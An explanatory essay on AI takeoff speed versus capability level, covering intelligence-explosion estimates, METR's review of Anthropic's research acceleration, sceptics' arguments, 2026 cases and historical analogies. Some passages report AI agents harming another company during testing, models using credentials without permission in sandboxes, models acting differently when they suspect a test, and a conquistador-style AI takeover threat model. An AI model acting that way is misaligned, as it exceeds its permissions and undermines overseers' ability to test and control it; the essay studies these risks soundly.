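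Such rapid progress could bring cures and great wealth, and AI advisers could help people make better decisions, so they don't claim it would be worse overall than progress at the usual pace. They worry that some decisions would be made before good advisers were available, and that competition would discourage waiting. If a dangerous technology makes a country richer or stronger, the countries most willing to take shortcuts on safety get ahead, and more careful countries may lower their standards to keep up.

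### A lead of a few months

Rapid growth can also turn a small lead into a large difference in power. If one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and the number of expert-level AI workers each can run doubles every year, the leader can run about 1.4 times as many as the rival. If the number doubles every month, the same lead lets it run 64 times as many.

This happens only if the lead stays at six months. Kokotajlo came to recognise that the lead is likely to stay that long only if the leader makes most of its progress through its own research. Otherwise the rival speeds up too. If progress that used to take the rival six months now takes half a month, the lead shrinks to half a month, and the leader again has only about 1.4 times as many workers as the rival.

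Chan and colleagues say that a country could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in hacking, and that this prospect could tempt its rivals to threaten it or strike first. So a war could begin before any country had a decisive advantage, or even if the expected intelligence explosion never came.

### The September 2026 warning

These fears became much more prominent on 28 September 2026, when Chan and colleagues published their paper on the intelligence explosion. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent modern AI, and senior figures at OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. In the Axios article *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) reported that the authors consider such an explosion far from certain but think there would be little time to adjust if it came.

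There is evidence that AI is taking over AI research. Anthropic, for example, reported that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026. If AI did all of this work, progress would speed up only while *r*, the returns to research effort, was above 1. Studies of three subfields of AI research gave central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9.

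From the averages of these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly AI software would improve if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back:

- The efficiency of training now doubles about every 4.5 months through better software alone.
- After full automation, each doubling would take about 76 percent as long as the one before, so the second would take about 3.4 months and the third about 2.6.
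- Nine doublings would take about 17 months in total, and by then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. A year's worth of progress at the present pace would take about five weeks.

The inputs to this calculation are very uncertain. For two of the three subfields, the plausible range for *r* extends well below 1, where progress would slow down. The estimates also come from years when companies were rapidly adding computing power, so some of the gains credited to better software may have come from more chips. But most estimates leave out improvements developers make after the main training run, and including them would raise *r*.

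Other obstacles could matter more than *r*. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and the limited evidence suggests that a fixed stock of chips could not support an explosion if these experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments must grow this way. Data could also run short in fields where AI can't check its own answers, and a few tasks that AI does badly could delay the rest. Chan and colleagues conclude only that a software-driven explosion is consistent with the evidence, not that one is coming.

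Defences may fall behind even if AI helps the defenders. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and inject it into one person at a time. In computer security the two sides are more evenly matched, because software can deliver both attacks and repairs quickly.

The paper makes three main requests of governments:

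- **Find out what is happening inside AI companies.** Governments should consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast their systems are improving. Independent inspectors could also test new systems before the companies use them internally, or work inside the companies as inspectors do in nuclear power plants.
- **Prepare ways to slow an explosion down.** The options include safety conditions for continuing research, the power to pause particular work in data centres, and "a speed limit on capabilities growth". Countries would also need ways to check that their rivals were keeping to any agreement.
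- **Get society ready.** Governments should draw up emergency plans, strengthen defences against AI-assisted attacks, and make sure that their own use of AI respects the law.

Chan and colleagues want much of this in place beforehand because progress during an explosion would outpace normal policymaking. They also recognise that governments could abuse these powers, for example by slowing research at every company except a favoured one.

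### How slow growth could be worse

A sudden danger can make people more careful than a gradual one. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. Before physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, switched on their largest collider, they examined whether it could produce something that would destroy the Earth. In both cases they concluded it was safe to go ahead. They could check beforehand because they knew exactly which event might be dangerous.

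In a slow takeoff, each model might be only slightly stronger than the last. If the last one caused no disaster, developers can reasonably argue that the next small step needs no special review. After fifty such steps, they may have a system they would never have dared to build all at once. Each uneventful release also makes the people who warned about it look foolish. By the time the danger is clear, hospitals, banks and armies may depend too heavily on AI for anyone to switch it off.

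Slower growth also gives more competitors time to build dangerous systems. A sudden breakthrough might leave one careful company in control of the only such system, but over twenty years dozens of companies and governments could build their own. Safety would then depend on the least careful of them. Having more competitors would make it harder for any one to dominate, but would also create more opportunities for a serious mistake.

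Even so, a clear threshold helps only if people can see it coming. The nuclear physicists could calculate from theory what temperature and density a runaway reaction would need. AI developers have no comparable way to calculate which training run will produce a system capable of taking over. A fast takeoff could therefore leave them with no obvious moment to stop and very little time to correct a mistake. Slow growth at least leaves time for a visible failure to change people's minds.

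### Starting early and growing slowly

Even if slow growth is safer, it doesn't necessarily follow that companies should delay building powerful AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that the safest combination is "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents the strongest case its writers could construct for this view, though they don't fully accept it.

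The main concern is unused computing power, which researchers call a compute overhang. Suppose governments ban larger training runs for four years while the supply of chips keeps doubling every year. When the ban ends, a company can use 16 times as much computing power at once. Without the ban, it would have gone through four doublings and could have studied its models after each one. Someone who fears sudden jumps might therefore want developers to use new chips as they become available.

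A second reason to start early is that a few companies can agree to slow down more easily than many can. When the essay appeared in 2023, only a handful of companies were building the most advanced AI. All were Western, and most accepted that AI could be dangerous. Training also needed so much hardware that it was fairly obvious who was doing it.

The essay also argues that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month beforehand, because safety researchers could experiment on very powerful systems instead of guessing how they would behave, and because governments tend to act only once they face a problem. One commenter guessed that a pause gains about six months now but loses three months later. If so, the pause is a net loss whenever a month during takeoff is worth more than twice as much as a month now. Another commenter thought a month during takeoff was worth ten times as much for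 research on AI's aims.

But nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff. Another commenter objected that its speed depends mostly on the technology, so a company that hurries now may get a takeoff that is both early and fast. Governments could also avoid an overhang by limiting chip production along with training, since a few countries could interrupt the fragile chip supply chain. Coordination has also become harder. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that AI models anyone can download were only about four months behind the best private ones.

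The argument also treats computing power mainly as something companies use to train larger models. In a software-driven explosion, the same chips would run the automated researchers. A company that had bought as many chips as possible to avoid an overhang would then have a larger automated workforce when AI became able to do the research. Buying chips early makes progress smoother before that point but could make it faster afterwards.

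### Whether the outside world sets a speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor think the world has much more time than these arguments suggest, even if AI improves quickly. In their view, AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and deployment is slow. Developers must turn a model into useful products, people must learn to use them, and organisations and laws must adapt. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it. An AI cannot remove these obstacles by redesigning itself.

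Their original essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but over more than two decades, because companies could not safely put thousands of unproven cars on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar limit wherever mistakes are costly and simulation is a poor substitute for experience. They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, though its use accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

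The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, replied in 2025 that the speed of adoption depends on the boldest users rather than the most cautious institutions. Hospitals have been slow to adopt official AI tools, but in one study 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. The group also doubts that learning from experience must take decades. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and AI might learn as quickly if it came to need as little practice.

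In the group's scenario, the most important users are the AI companies themselves. They know the technology better than anyone, face little regulation, and can put a new model to work on research as soon as it is ready. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen inside a company while hospitals and airports were still using old software.

The Hugging Face break-in supports the AI Futures Project on this point. OpenAI was only testing the agents, yet they harmed another company. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that an internal test also counts as deployment. But then deployment can happen almost instantly, without the customers, regulators and training courses that slow it down elsewhere. The speed limits they describe are most convincing for dangers that require the wider economy to hand work over to AI, such as mass unemployment, and offer less protection from systems that can do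 harm from inside a laboratory.

The two sides later agreed, in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. They also agreed that AI able to do virtually everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a laboratory can produce such a system, because they think it would have to learn from the real world at the real world's pace. They concede that their whole view is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement occurs.

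### Six conditions for a fast catastrophe

Even a superintelligence might need a long time to become dangerous. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, breaks the usual story of a fast catastrophe into six conditions, where "fast" means within minutes to a couple of weeks:

1. A superintelligent AI exists.
2. It either already has the knowledge it needs to cause a catastrophe or still lacks some of it.
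3. If it lacks some, it acquires the rest quickly.
4. It quickly turns this knowledge into control over something that could cause a catastrophe, such as weapons or vital infrastructure.
5. Its knowledge and control together make it able to carry out the catastrophe.
6. It quickly uses that ability to do harm.

The third condition looks weakest if the AI needs a new physical technology. Thinking faster doesn't make cells grow or metals corrode more quickly. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. Drug trials take years partly because researchers have to wait to see what happens to the patients.

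Luuk tests this condition with a simulation in which an AI chooses which ideas to try. It picks the best available idea with probability *b* and a random one otherwise. If a fraction *f* of the ideas would work, it chooses a useful one with probability *b* + (1 − *b*)*f*. Luuk sets *b* at 0.9 for a superintelligence and 0.1 for an ordinary researcher. If one idea in ten would work, the superintelligence succeeds 91 percent of the time and the ordinary researcher 19 percent, so the superintelligence makes progress almost five times as fast. Its advantage grows as good ideas become rarer, but it can never exceed nine times.

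Slow experiments limit the superintelligence further. Even an AI that always chose the best idea took about 900 units of time to finish in the simulated physical world, compared with about nine in a digital one, where each test was a hundred times faster.

But the limit of nine follows from the values Luuk chose for *b*. The simulation also assumes that intelligence only helps an AI decide which idea to test next, but a good scientist can design tests that rule out many ideas at once. Suppose one of 1,000 chemicals is causing a reaction. Finding it takes about 500 tests on average if you test them one at a time, but only ten if you test half of the remaining chemicals together each time. A superintelligence might therefore need far fewer experiments than Luuk's model implies, though it would still have to wait for each one to finish.

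The third condition is much easier to meet if the AI can do everything through computers. It can try thousands of ways into a network in the time a biologist needs to grow one culture of cells. Luuk accepts this exception and concludes that people should focus on the fourth condition, by requiring approval from several people or a physical key for the most dangerous actions. In the digital simulation, adding these approval steps cut the superintelligence's advantage over an ordinary researcher from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

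Companies have commercial reasons to remove such steps, since each one makes their AI slower and less useful. If they removed the steps during a slow takeoff, a superintelligence could meet the fourth condition on its first day.

Luuk's six conditions are enough for a fast catastrophe, but Luuk notes that they are not all necessary, because an AI could cause a disaster by accident. The definition of "fast" is much narrower than what most people in this debate have in mind. A takeover that unfolded over nine months would count as slow, even though a government that needs two years to pass and enforce a law could not respond in time.

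## What does the record of 2025 and 2026 show?

How long a government has to respond depends on how fast AI is improving. For years outsiders could judge this only from public models and from what AI companies chose to reveal. In August 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examine its internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far on whether AI has begun to speed up AI research.

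### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied the company's records of test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that software can grade.

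*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the capability scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

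METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, so if the pace doubled, it would have risen by about 20 percent without AI's help. Readers can't check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms. Anthropic said the redacted details could help its competitors.

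Anthropic had a financial reason to make its research seem to be progressing quickly. It was about to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, as Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. But its public statements had understated the speedup. Anthropic said in an August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Using figures from a private version of that report, METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

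The assessment supports one part of the case for worrying about speed, since it suggests that the pace of AI progress can double within about a year. It doesn't show that the pace will keep rising. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". However, Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, a report for the Associated Press, that METR found no shortage of data or computing power holding Anthropic back.

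In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe. So progress had already sped up considerably while the level of capability was, in METR's judgement, still fairly safe. Someone who worries about the level could reasonably say that the acceleration matters only because of the level of capability it leads to.

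### How much faster the researchers work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. AI improves through more training computation and through better software. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four without extra growth in computation, software has to contribute three units. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra assumes that software is improving two to three times as fast as before.
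2. Better software requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, progress rises with the square root of the work. Software progress that is two to three times as fast therefore needs four to nine times as much work.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more work still. Cotra's guess is about ten times as much.

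Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about twelve times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure. But the squaring in the second step makes the result very sensitive to METR's estimate. METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were closer to 1.3 or 3 than to 2. If AI caused all of the acceleration, the first two steps, using the simple numbers above, give about 2.6 times as much work for an acceleration of 1.3 and 25 times as much for an acceleration of 3.

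The companies' own figures show that AI now does much of the work, but they are weaker evidence about the pace. According to Salvaggio, Anthropic said in May that its Claude models had written 80 percent of the code it added to its software. In a securities filing in October, the company said the share was above 90 percent in September. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, a researcher who used to spend half the day coding would work only twice as fast, unless AI also helped with the other half.

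Anthropic's code output had grown eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, and Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to work out how much this had helped research. If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, and coding had taken half of everyone's time, even instant coding could only have doubled the output. The eightfold rise rules out such a strict limit. Coding may have become more than twenty times as fast while other work still held researchers back, or it may have sped up much less while researchers came to rely on code for more of their work. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

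OpenAI published more direct evidence in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). It estimated that when staff gave its AI agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46 percent without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users. AI was clearly becoming more useful for research, but in October it still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

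### One speed-up or a continuing acceleration

If AI's help is compounding, progress should keep accelerating. But it may instead have sped up once and then stayed at the new rate, as the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggested in a comment on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Anthropic's scores did not speed up then but made a similar jump in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was simply getting the same benefit later.

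Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, had already linked the earlier acceleration to reasoning models. It fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. If Anthropic's later jump had the same cause, that would also help explain why METR found a smaller acceleration across all developers than at Anthropic alone.

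The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the results from public models alone could be read as a single jump, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. But both numbers are well inside METR's confidence interval, so the difference between them is weak evidence. The next year should provide better evidence, because a one-off gain from reasoning models would leave Anthropic's scores rising at about their present rate, while compounding help from AI should make them rise faster still.

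It is also unclear from the newest public scores whether progress has sped up. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index, five points above the previous record. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gain equals about four months of progress at that rate. Epoch said the result beat the earlier trend, but one model can do that without the trend getting steeper.

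### The sceptics' case

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that test scores make AI look far more useful than it is. Extrapolating from test scores suggests that the best models of September 2026 have an 80 percent chance of completing a task about 27 hours long. Data from real work inside the companies puts that length at about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The gap is partly because the companies' data came from different models, but even for the same models, the test-based estimates are 33 times too long at OpenAI and 41 times too long at Google.

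These figures are compatible with OpenAI's. An agent that completes nearly half of all three-hour tasks might succeed 80 percent of the time only on much shorter ones. The 80 percent standard matters because errors accumulate when nobody catches them. An AI that gets each step right 80 percent of the time will complete a twenty-step project correctly about 1 percent of the time. A person who checks every step can still save a lot of time with the same AI. So Naam's evidence is strong evidence against AI running research by itself this year, but much weaker evidence against METR's finding that AI helps people do research faster. Naam also notes that Anthropic has not published comparable data.

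Naam had made the broader case against an explosion in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). Naam expects AI to improve very rapidly but estimates that the self-improvement loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If a loop sustains itself when each gain in AI produces an equally large further gain, this estimate means that each gain now produces a further one only 10 to 20 percent as large. Even at 20 percent, an initial improvement of 100 units would lead to 20 more, then 4, then less than 1, for a total of 125. The loop would add a useful 25 percent but would not cause an explosion.

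*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026) splits the same loop into links, such as the effect of better AI on research and of more research on AI. If a 10 percent improvement in AI makes research 5 percent more productive, and that improves AI by a further 2 percent, the loop has a strength of 0.2. Wu's rough calculation suggests the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger. Wu also warns AI could get better at the tests used in AI research without getting better at most other valuable work.

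Doing more research tasks also does not necessarily lead to more discoveries. In *Could AI Slow Science?* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the number of scientific papers has grown exponentially for a century without a matching increase in the pace of progress. Progress may depend more on good ideas, and on other scientists having enough attention to recognise them, than on the number of papers. AI companies may be less affected by this problem because they can often test an idea by training a model with it, but these tests are expensive, so someone still has to choose which ideas to test.

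The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general objection in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). An intelligence explosion requires intelligence to grow faster and faster for a long time, and Thorstad thinks such a strong claim needs much better evidence than its defenders have offered. Thorstad cites diminishing returns and bottlenecks, and also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance, as in chess.

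However, the chess example depends partly on the scale. Under the standard Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises steadily, but its scoring ratio against a fixed opponent grows exponentially. Whether progress in intelligence counts as explosive also depends on the measure, and the danger depends on what the AI can do to the world.

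In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) takes a middle position and expected at least a year of rapid progress, helped by very good coding assistants, but no fast takeoff. If the sceptics are right, there is less reason to fear that developers will have only weeks or months to correct their mistakes, but AI could still reach a dangerous level of capability over some years.

### Patel's replies

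In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel agrees with the sceptics that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and says that a model that can solve a Millennium Prize problem still can't edit his videos. But he thinks AI research, like mathematics, has many results that a computer can check. If AI became very good only at AI research, it could still produce new systems that were better at everything else. Patel expects this to bring as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3, from 2020, and GPT-6.

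One critic objects that the hard part of AI research is deciding what to measure without letting the AI cheat. Patel replies that good measures already exist. Developers can check how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Methods that improve one ability also tend to improve others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also works for writing and images.

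The critic also doubted that AI could supply the data that new models learn from. Patel helped fund a study of language models' initial training on large bodies of text, which found that better data explained more of the progress since 2019 than better model designs did. The data improved mostly through filtering existing text and generating artificial text. AI researchers can do this without expert knowledge of other subjects, so Patel infers that automated researchers could do it too.

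These replies are a reason to expect AI research to be easier to automate than most work, but they don't show how quickly the research will speed up. Even a clear measure can require months of computation. OpenAI's agents also fail at many research tasks that take people only a few hours, so AI will have to improve a lot before Patel's argument fully applies.

### Harder tests, wider margins

Forecasters have had trouble keeping up with AI progress. In January 2026, the best model could succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person about five hours, and Cotra predicted that the best models would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later, its successor reached about twelve hours, as she reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). But METR had so few very long tasks to test it on that the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the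 earlier five-hour estimate is exact, task length could have barely changed or grown thirteenfold between the two models.

METR (2026) had the same difficulty with Claude Mythos 5, a more capable Anthropic model. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and could not find the limit of the model's abilities. METR judged that the model was probably about as good as the trend predicted, and that it could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The model had sometimes misread subtle instructions and focused on the wrong measures of success. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

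This is a problem for regulating AI by its capability level, because regulators need to know when a model has reached the dangerous level. Limiting speed is harder still, because speed is calculated from the difference between two measured levels, and an error in either one can make progress look much faster or slower than it is.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that some experts sharply changed their forecasts after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause. Mowshowitz still puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research during 2027 below 50 percent. These forecasts show how seriously well-informed people take the assessment, but they are mostly based on METR's findings and so add little independent evidence about AI.

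### A model that could hack too well

Some cases from 2026 allow a more direct comparison of the two dangers. In April, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The company gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Anthropic was responding to the model's level of capability. Criminals could have done serious damage with it even if it had taken ten years longer to build.

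But in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI also estimated that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. The gain in its ability to find flaws was less clear. Had progress followed the trend, a similar ability to exploit flaws would have appeared in about November. That would have given defenders more time to prepare, though without a model that strong to help them find what needed fixing.

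The restriction gave defenders some of that time back and let them use the model. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The case supports the view that some abilities need special protection however quickly they arrive. It also shows why speed matters, since the protection worked partly by giving defenders a couple of months' head start on attackers.

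### Weaknesses in cryptography

Speed matters even more when a defence takes years to install. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models at each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newest US encryption standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

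The danger comes from what these models can discover. A model that could find such weaknesses in 2050 would threaten any system still using the vulnerable algorithms, but this would matter much less if everyone had already replaced them. A capability that is dangerous in one year can therefore be nearly harmless in another if people have prepared for it.

Replacing cryptography is slow because it is built into so many programs and devices, some of which nobody maintains. Both companies brought forward their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027, but many hospitals and small businesses will probably take much longer. If freely downloadable models were only a few months behind the best private ones in this ability too, and AI kept improving at its recent pace, outsiders might rediscover the weaknesses before most organisations finished switching. Secrecy helps only until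 someone else finds the weaknesses, whereas slower AI progress would give organisations more time to switch.

Attackers can also copy encrypted messages now and read them once they learn how to break the encryption. Switching to better standards later won't protect messages already copied. For secrets that must be kept for decades, the damage may therefore depend less on how fast AI improves than on whether it ever becomes capable of breaking the encryption.

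### A stronger model that broke fewer rules

More capable AI does not always behave worse. Anthropic tested several models in computer environments it had deliberately left poorly secured, to see whether they would use passwords or files without permission. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of the scenarios and Mythos 5.2, released about five months later, in 3.1 percent.

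The rate of misbehavior fell by a factor of about 13, which counts against any simple rule that danger rises with capability. The fall also shows that developers can sometimes correct a serious fault while AI is improving rapidly. However, a model that misbehaves less often can still be more dangerous if it can do much more harm when it does. If nothing else changed, the expected harm would be lower unless each incident became more than about 13 times as damaging.

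Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96 percent of cases an early version considered whether its behaviour was being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect how the model acts when it suspects a test. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

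More time would help researchers find out whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested, for example by comparing its test results with records of its ordinary use. But if models keep getting better at recognising tests as they become more capable, the tests could become less informative, and developers would be less sure of what they had built even if progress were slow.

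## What can analogies from history and fiction show?

When tests can't settle how an AI system will behave, people often reason by comparing advanced AI to tigers, conquistadors, atomic bombs or the robots of science fiction. Many of these comparisons suggest a view about whether the danger comes from AI's level of capability or the speed of its growth.

*Analogy bank for AI safety* explains how arguments from analogy work with an example about cigarettes. Governments regulate cigarettes, and AI is like cigarettes in that it might do more harm than good, so governments should regulate AI. Such an argument works only if the two things share the features that helped to cause the outcome. Many countries ban smoking in bars because smoke harms people who didn't choose to smoke, so someone who wants similar rules for AI needs to show that AI harms bystanders. Pointing out that rich companies sell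 both products would not help.

One way to tell whether an analogy concerns level or speed is to imagine that the stronger side had taken ten times as long to become strong. The analogy is about speed if the extra time would have saved the weaker side, and about level if the weaker side would still have lost.

### Apes, rabbits and tigers

Chimpanzees are stronger than people of the same size, yet their survival in the wild now depends mostly on what people do. Many who fear superintelligence think humans could end up in the same position. The comparison gives some support to the view that the danger comes from AI's level of capability, since the slow rise of humans did not protect the apes. Human ancestors split from those of chimpanzees more than five million years ago and took nearly all of that time to become a serious threat to chimpanzees.

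But individual cleverness was only one cause of human dominance. People 50,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours but far less power over other animals. Our power grew later through larger numbers, wider cooperation and knowledge that each generation passed on. AI systems could have all of these advantages, because a company can run millions of copies and share what one copy learns with all the others. So the analogy is a better reason to fear a large population of AI systems than to fear a single brilliant one.

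The comparison with apes and humans is much weaker as evidence that extra time is useless. People build and test AI systems, decide which ones to keep, and can study them while they are still weak. Apes did none of this with humans, and they could not have used another million years to prepare because they had no idea what was coming.

In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, Smith (2026) predicts that humans will soon lose their place as the most intelligent beings on the planet, and that from then on "we'll all be sleeping next to a tiger". His pet rabbit, like most pets, is weaker than its owner. When it bit his finger by accident while trying to move a towel, he needed only ointment and a plaster. A tiger making the same mistake would have killed him.

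The rabbit and the tiger make the same mistake, and the tiger does more harm only because it is stronger. Likewise, an AI that deletes the wrong file does more damage if it runs a power grid than if it runs a shop's website. The analogy is only about the level of capability, since a tiger that grew up more slowly would bite just as hard.

However, strength affects how bad an accident is, not how often accidents happen. Horses are strong enough to kill their riders and occasionally do, but people have bred and trained them for thousands of years and mostly accept the risk. Smith's comparison leaves out similar improvements in AI behavior, such as the thirteenfold fall in rule-breaking between Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2.

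The choice of animal in an analogy can also decide the conclusion in advance. Matthew Barnett, whose criticism *Analogy bank for AI safety* recommends, made this complaint in 2024. One of his examples was a comparison Ajeya Cotra had passed on from a podcast, in which developing AI is like raising a lion cub or baby chimpanzee that may be charming when young but could attack its owner as an adult. Barnett asked why she had not chosen a golden retriever. The chimpanzee shows that a well-raised animal can turn out to be dangerous, but it gives no reason to think that AI is more like a chimpanzee than a dog.

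Barnett accepts analogies as a way to explain an idea but objects when they replace a detailed argument about how AI works. He argues that anyone who uses past cases as evidence should collect all the relevant ones, including counterexamples, and count how often the feared outcome occurred.

Some readers replied that Barnett was doing something similar. He expected AI to join society gradually, while people shaped and inspected it and regulation increased, and he called this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. One critic objected that deciding which trends will continue also depends on intuition. That is true, but a forecast about regulation can turn out wrong within a few years, while nobody can say what evidence would count against the chimpanzee analogy. Another reader suggested always giving two rival analogies and explaining where AI falls between them.

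### Small forces that conquered empires

Conquests are better evidence than animals in one way, because the people on both sides could plan, negotiate and learn. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three commanders who defeated much larger societies in the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés attacked the Aztec empire in Mexico, and Francisco Pizarro attacked the even larger Inca empire in Peru. Afonso de Albuquerque set out to control Indian Ocean trade for Portugal by seizing the region's most important ports.

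| | Cortés | Pizarro | Afonso |
|---|---|---|---|
| European soldiers | About 500 in 1519 | 168 in 1532 | Usually about 1,000 |
| Outcome | Aztec capital fell in 1521 | Spanish control complete by 1572 | Plan largely achieved by 1513 |
| Local allies | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors at the final siege | Some Inca generals and their forces | Crucial to his success |
| Disease | Smallpox killed many on all sides | An epidemic was under way when he arrived | No part |
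| Technology | Steel armour, horses and guns, all new to the Aztecs | The same, all new to the Incas | Somewhat better ships, armour and cannons |

Kokotajlo doesn't think technology can explain all this. Armoured soldiers could still be killed, gunpowder ran short, and some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo asks readers to imagine that Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and left. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country much better.

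He thinks the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy, mainly because of their experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy what had worked for Cortés, including taking the emperor hostage. The Portuguese had spent more than a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa.

Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might not need astonishing new weapons to take over. Better software for hacking, military drones and propaganda could be enough. It might also win through human followers. People with AI advisers could defeat people without them, and the advisers could gradually become the real rulers.

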